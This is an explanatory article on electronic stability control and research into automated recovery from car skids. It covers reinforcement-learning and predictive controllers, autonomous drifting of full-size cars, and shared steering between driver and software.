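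Worn tyres have a similar effect in the rain. If wear lowers the friction coefficient on a wet road from 0.6 to 0.4, the highest speed at which the car can take a bend of 100-metre radius falls from 87 to 71 km/h. A driver who enters at 80 km/h would get round on good tyres and run wide on worn ones, with or without ESC. If only the rear tyres are worn, ESC is more likely to help, because the tail slides first and the system can brake a front wheel that still grips.

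Worn tyres also aquaplane at lower speeds because their shallow grooves carry away less water. ESC can do little while the tyres are floating. Crash reports rarely record the depth of the water, so aquaplaning crashes among cars with ESC are hard to count.

Loss of control causes about 561 injury crashes a year on South Australia's high-speed rural roads, 33 of them fatal. To study how ESC would act in real crashes, Mackenzie reconstructed ten scenarios from detailed investigations of crashes on such roads, including one on an unsealed road with a crest and several in which the vehicle hit a tree. A computer model of a driver steered a simulated car, and Mackenzie adjusted the inputs until the car followed the path of the real one. Some crashes needed several versions because more than one set of inputs fitted.

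Mackenzie then simulated each crash again with ESC on, using a model of the system from Bosch. The simulations recorded when ESC braked each wheel, how hard and for how long, and how this changed the car's sideslip, direction and distance from its intended path. These simulations are closer to real driving than the sine with dwell test, because a crash on a rural road may begin when two wheels drop onto a gravel shoulder and the driver steers back too sharply.

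Mackenzie also tried starting each crash 5 km/h slower, or with a paved shoulder, but these changes made the results unreliable. The method therefore could not show what difference a lower entry speed would make. The simulated drivers could not become overconfident or be surprised when the system intervened, so the comparison measures only the effect of the braking.

Crash recorders in many newer cars store the steering angle, speed and brake use from the last few seconds before an impact, and some also store whether ESC was active. With enough of these recordings, researchers could see whether drivers who skidded despite having ESC entered the bend too fast, countersteered too long or did nothing.

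## Controllers that recover a car already skidding

When ESC fails to prevent a skid, the driver has to recover from it, and several research groups are trying to automate that recovery. ESC works mainly in conditions where the car would stabilise by itself if the driver held the steering wheel still, so it only has to keep the car within those conditions. Once the rear tyres have slid far enough, the car will spin unless the skid is corrected. A recovery controller has to bring the car back to stable conditions, using the steering and accelerator as well as the brakes.

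### The plane of sideslip and yaw rate

Engineers show the difference on a graph of sideslip angle against yaw rate. Each point is a possible state of the car, and an arrow at each point shows how that state will change. When the front wheels are straight, the centre of the graph, where the car neither slides nor rotates, is a stable point, meaning that the arrows from nearby states lead back to it.

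The graph also has balance points for a drift to the left and a drift to the right, at which the car could in theory slide round a circle forever. They are unstable in the same way as a ball on a horse's saddle, which rolls back to the middle if pushed forwards but falls off if pushed sideways, so a driver holding a drift has to keep adjusting the steering and throttle. Ilie and colleagues point out that from many other states the car moves away from all of these points, including the stable one.

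A formula that follows from the analysis by Gan and colleagues shows why a drift cannot hold itself:

D = k<sub>f</sub>k<sub>r</sub>L² / (mIv²) + (k<sub>r</sub>l<sub>r</sub> − k<sub>f</sub>l<sub>f</sub>) / I

k<sub>f</sub> and k<sub>r</sub> are how much side force the front and rear tyres gain per radian of added slip angle, and l<sub>f</sub> and l<sub>r</sub> are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles. L is the wheelbase, m the car's mass, v its speed, and I its resistance to rotation. A balance point is a saddle if D is negative. In a drift, the rear tyres are past their peak and lose force as they slip more, so k<sub>r</sub> is negative, while k<sub>f</sub> is still positive. Both terms of D are then negative at any speed, so the balance point is a saddle.

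As the driver turns the front wheels further, the stable point and one of the unstable points on the graph move closer together. Past a critical steering angle they merge and disappear, and the car no longer has a steady turn to settle into. A turning moment from electric motors or from braking one side of the car can have the same effect. Gan and colleagues therefore recalculate the limits of safe sliding for the steering and motor forces available, instead of using one fixed boundary.

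Two cars with the same sideslip angle can need very different help. Suppose the car from the earlier examples, travelling at 90 km/h on snow, has its nose 20 degrees to the left of its direction of travel. If it is rotating left at 15 degrees per second, its sideslip angle grows by at least 8 degrees per second. If it is rotating right at the same rate, the angle shrinks at least that fast, and the main task is to stop the rotation in time.

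Some skids cannot be recovered. Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, estimate where these begin by calculating what happens if the driver countersteers fully and takes all power off the wheels. If the car still spins, almost nothing else would have saved it. A recovery controller could correct the skids that lie between this boundary and the region where a car settles by itself.

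### A racing policy that learned to recover

Ilie and colleagues trained a controller for these skids by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns measurements of the car into commands. Their policy first learned to race a simulated one-tenth-scale car, with a reward for progress along the track and a penalty for leaving it. It earned no reward for drifting itself, but learned to drift through corners because that was the fastest way round. This training took the equivalent of two weeks of non-stop driving.

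The researchers then started the car in a skid on a straight lane and changed the reward. The policy now earned 100 points for recovering, lost 50 for leaving the lane, and lost one for every second it took. It trained for about six more days of simulated driving.

To count as recovered, the car had to meet all of these conditions at once:

- its front wheels were within 10 degrees of straight ahead
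- its sideslip angle was no more than 4 degrees and its yaw rate no more than 10 degrees per second
- it pointed within 5 degrees of the lane's direction and was no more than 1.1 metres from the middle of the lane
- its sideslip and yaw rate were not changing too fast.

The car also failed if it strayed more than 1.1 metres from the middle at any time on the way.

Earlier researchers each defined recovery differently, which made their results hard to compare. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, required less than 1 degree of sideslip for 100 consecutive time steps. In a study of rear-end collisions by Yin and colleagues, the car only had to come to a stop. Ilie and colleagues based their definition on the stable point in the plane, which gives it a physical meaning, but the car has to meet it only for an instant. The limits on rates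 of change were supposed to rule out a car that was merely passing through, but they allow the sideslip angle to change by 400 degrees per second, enough to cross the whole permitted range in a fiftieth of a second.

The researchers tested the policies and two conventional controllers from 294 starting states, combining seven sideslip angles, seven yaw rates, two speeds and three headings. One conventional controller, a path tracker called Stanley after the robot car it was designed for, steers according to the car's heading and distance from the path. The other, a predictive controller, uses a simplified tyre model to repeatedly calculate the best commands for the next few moments.

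| Controller | States recovered, out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Stanley path tracker | 38 |
| Predictive controller | 43 |
| Policy trained only to recover | 94 |
| Policy trained only to race | 95 |
| Policy trained to race, then to recover | 109 |

The last policy recovered from 71 more states than the path tracker, an improvement of 186.8 percent. That percentage depends heavily on which states were tested, and a milder set of skids would have made the path tracker look better. The researchers widened the range until no controller could recover from the most extreme states, so even the best policy failed in 63 percent of cases.

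The policy trained only on racing recovered cars about as well as the one trained only on recovery. It could handle cars that were rotating towards a larger sideslip angle, probably because it had often had to end a drift at the exit of a corner. Training the recovery policy on a wider range of skids did not make up for the lack of racing. But adding racing to recovery training let the policy recover from only 15 more of the 294 states, and the paper gives a single result for each policy, so it is hard to tell how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

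They then retrained the policy for a real one-tenth-scale car, with plastic covers on its tyres to make it slide on a smooth floor. Recorded commands put the car into one of three skids before the controller took over. Data from one of the 180 runs was corrupted, leaving 179.

| Typical starting state | Recovered by path tracker | Recovered by retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: 6° sideslip, 45° per second | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
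| Medium: 19° sideslip, 92° per second | 4 of 30 | 28 of 29 |
| Hard: 28° sideslip, 120° per second | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

These large differences show that the policy works outside the simulator. But the path tracker is a weak baseline because it kept the speed constant, so it could not brake or accelerate to help the car recover. Neither conventional controller could brake a single wheel as ESC does, so the experiments do not show that the policy would beat ESC. In Andersson's simulator study, drivers with ESC on almost always recovered from a side impact, which suggests that ESC can already correct some skids of this kind.

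The lane was also very wide for the size of the car. If friction stays the same, a car ten times as long behaves similarly at about 3.2 times the speed, and everything takes about 3.2 times as long. The hard skid would then correspond to a full-size car travelling at about 36 km/h and rotating at 38 degrees per second. The car would typically need almost 4 seconds to recover, in a lane 22 metres wide. A real lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so some of these recoveries might have taken the car off the road or into oncoming traffic.

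Cameras around the test area measured the car's position and movement 200 times a second, whereas a production car would have only its own, less reliable estimates. The road was always straight and empty. Nobody was driving, and the car stopped as soon as it had recovered or failed, so the experiment did not test what happens when the controller returns the steering to a driver.

### Drifting in full-size cars

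Full-size cars can drift by themselves. Wolverton's *Tandem Drifting on Autopilot* reports that engineers at Stanford University demonstrated this with a DeLorean in 2015, and Toyota Research Institute did so in 2022. In 2024 the two groups made two Toyota Supras drift together, with the second car closely following the first. The software in each car solved an optimisation problem up to 50 times a second to choose the steering, throttle and brakes. A driver sat in each car but did not control it.

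These controllers need a good model of the tyres, but tyres wear or get replaced. Toyota Research Institute's *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024) describes software that uses a neural network to update its model while the car is moving. The software could start and control a drift in a production vehicle even after changes to the vehicle had made the original model less accurate.

Drifting round a track shows that a computer can control a sliding car, but the car usually enters the slide on purpose and on a known surface. The Stanford and Toyota engineers have also tried their software on ice. Chris Gerdes, who leads the Stanford work, says it found useful manoeuvres there that production hardware could perform, but Wolverton's article, which quotes him, gives no measurements. In WardsAuto's *Test Car ‘Drifts’ Autonomously in World First*, Toyota's Avinash Balachandran suggested that future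 ESC systems could include such skills.

Other researchers have used drifting to avoid a collision. Ilie and colleagues describe a U-turn planned by Li, Zhang and Lin, in which a real vehicle slid round to avoid hitting an obstacle head-on, in conditions where automatic braking and steering failed. The researchers had to plan the path beforehand because the calculation was too slow to do on the move, and an emergency would leave no time to plan. A controller by Stano and colleagues drifted a car round the corner at a T-junction and did better than either braking with ABS or a conventional steering controller. It was designed to recalculate its commands as the car moved, but the researchers had not shown it on a real car.

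Such manoeuvres are worth attempting only in special cases, because a slide adds no grip. At 50 km/h on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car can stop in about 33 metres, but the tightest turn it can make at that speed has a radius of 66 metres. Braking in a straight line is therefore better if a wall blocks the road. A turn might help if the car would still be in a lorry's path after stopping.

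The tandem drift controller ran in real time, as did the policy on the small car, which gave new commands 100 times a second. Gan and colleagues' controller and the one in *Vehicle Drift Emergence* ran on real-time computers connected to a simulated car. Calculation speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle, except for manoeuvres as elaborate as the U-turn, but the controllers still lack reliable information about the road and the car's sideslip.

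### Sharing the controls

A recovery system could take over completely, as in Ilie and colleagues' experiment, or it could adjust what the driver does. Talbot, Brown and Gerdes (2023), in *Shared Control up to the Limits of Vehicle Handling*, tested the second approach in a full-size car with electronic steering, brakes and throttle. Their software follows the driver's commands when they are safe and changes them when the car would otherwise leave the road. It also prevents skids by managing the speed so that the car never exceeds its limit of grip.

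Toyota Research Institute's *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (2024) describes a controller that lets the driver slide the car as long as it can still recover. In tests with a full-size car drifting in circles, the software mostly did not intervene unless the car was about to spin or leave the track.

Dallas and colleagues found a much faster way to do this. They fitted an ellipse inside the recoverable region and calculated how far inside it the car was:

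h = d − (aβ² + bβr + cr²)

The sideslip angle is β, the yaw rate is r, and the other letters on the right are constants that set the shape of the ellipse. At the edge, h is zero. The software accepts the driver's commands if they satisfy this condition, where each dot stands for a rate of change and p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> are positive constants:

ḧ + p<sub>1</sub>ḣ + p<sub>0</sub>h ≥ 0

The closer the car gets to the edge of the ellipse, the more slowly the condition lets it approach. If the driver's commands would violate the condition, the software chooses the closest commands that satisfy it. In simulation, this calculation took less than 50 millionths of a second on average, which suggests that an ordinary car's computer might be fast enough to do it.

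The researchers tested the software while a person drifted a full-size experimental car in figures of eight. The car steered all four wheels to imitate a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The software cut the driving torque and added up to 315 degrees of countersteering, measured at the steering wheel, or about 21 degrees at the front wheels. In one sequence the sideslip angle stayed below 41 degrees. In a simulation of the same moment using the driver's own commands, the car spun.

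That simulation probably overstates the benefit. The driver was reacting to a car that the software was already helping, and might have countersteered more without that help. The imitation surface also had a known and constant friction coefficient, so the software was not tested against the sudden change of grip that causes many real skids. Still, the simulation is good evidence that software can correct a driver mid-slide without ending the slide.

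### What it would mean for the person at the wheel

In a car with a mechanical steering column, a controller that added 315 degrees of countersteering would spin the steering wheel almost a full turn in the driver's hands. Many people would grip it and resist, as drivers have done with milder automatic steering. Electronic steering avoids this because the front wheels can turn while the steering wheel stays still, but the steering wheel then no longer shows the driver where the front wheels point.

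Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues (2014), in *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation*, compared two versions of a steering system in a simulator. Thirty people swerved round an obstacle marked by pylons at 50 km/h and tried to stay on a road 6 metres wide. One version pushed the steering wheel in the right direction. Drivers felt the push, but it made no significant difference to how far they turned the wheel or where the car went. The other version turned the front wheels itself and overrode the driver. This kept the cars on the road, but people made unintended steering movements and hit pylons.

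They may have kept turning the steering wheel after the front wheels had stopped following it, and then had too much steering to undo when the system returned control. This happened even though the researchers had explained each version and let everyone practise it at least six times. A driver who first meets such a system in a real skid would probably do worse. However, the experiment did not involve a skid, and the system was built only to keep the car on the road and had no information about the pylons.

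Leaving the steering to the driver would avoid the problem. *All-Wheel Torque Vectoring for Driver-in-the-Loop Drifting*, a thesis from Delft, describes a system that controls the slide by changing the torque at each wheel. It kept the car stable in simulated drifts with a driver involved. But a driver who freezes or steers the wrong way in a skid most needs help with the steering.

How much help drivers need depends on their skill. Birkemeyer, Naidu P.M and colleagues (2025), in *Study on Driver-Dependent Stabilization Capabilities for Safe Chassis Control*, put 52 people in a simulator and made the car oversteer suddenly. Novices could stabilise the car in roughly the same states where a computer model predicted it would settle without any correction, so their steering seems to have added little. Average and expert drivers recovered from worse skids. A system that steps in at the novice's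 limit would interrupt an expert who has the slide under control, while one that waits for the expert's limit would act too late for a novice. Birkemeyer and colleagues suggest adapting the system to the driver, but it would first have to estimate the driver's skill, which would be hard because most people rarely skid.

False alarms would be more dangerous in a recovery system than in ESC. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 90 km/h on a dry road, rotates at 9.3 degrees per second when its front wheels turn by 2 degrees. Simmermacher's drivers could safely handle only 7 or 8 degrees per second at similar speeds. A recovery system needs to steer much further than 2 degrees, so a wrong sideslip estimate could put a car that was driving normally into the next lane before the driver could react.

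A driver who is already skidding would probably understand a system that straightens the car, because the driver is trying to do the same thing. If the car instead starts a slide to avoid a collision, the driver may take the swinging tail for a fault, a clear case of automation surprise. The driver might then brake or steer against the manoeuvre, and software that follows the driver's commands would have to either carry them out or override them. The manual also couldn't list every situation in which the car might start a slide. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence*, the controller was instructed only to get round a track quickly, and it began to drift as it went faster. The paper also cites a winter test of collision avoidance in which a car drifted without being instructed to.

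None of these experiments put an ordinary, unprepared driver in a car that was deliberately made to slide. Dallas and colleagues' driver was drifting on purpose and knew what the car would do. Researchers can now study such situations fairly safely with the setup in *Combining Virtual Reality and Steer-by-Wire Systems to Validate Driver Assistance Concepts* (Weiss, Talbot and Gerdes, 2022), in which a driver wearing a virtual reality headset drives a real car that behaves on a dry track as if it were on snow. The driver feels the car slide, but any traffic exists only in the headset. Weiss and colleagues used the setup to test shared control while cornering on simulated snow, but left open how to tell whether the driver and the system work well together.

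Toyota Research Institute's *Driver/Vehicle Performance & Safety* says that the company wants to make expert skills available to ordinary drivers without replacing those drivers. It is unclear whether drivers would become more skilled themselves, since earlier research on shared control measured its immediate benefits. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed a system that shares the steering with people to teach them to drive at the limit of grip. A recovery system in an everyday car would teach its driver little of this, because it would act only in rare emergencies.
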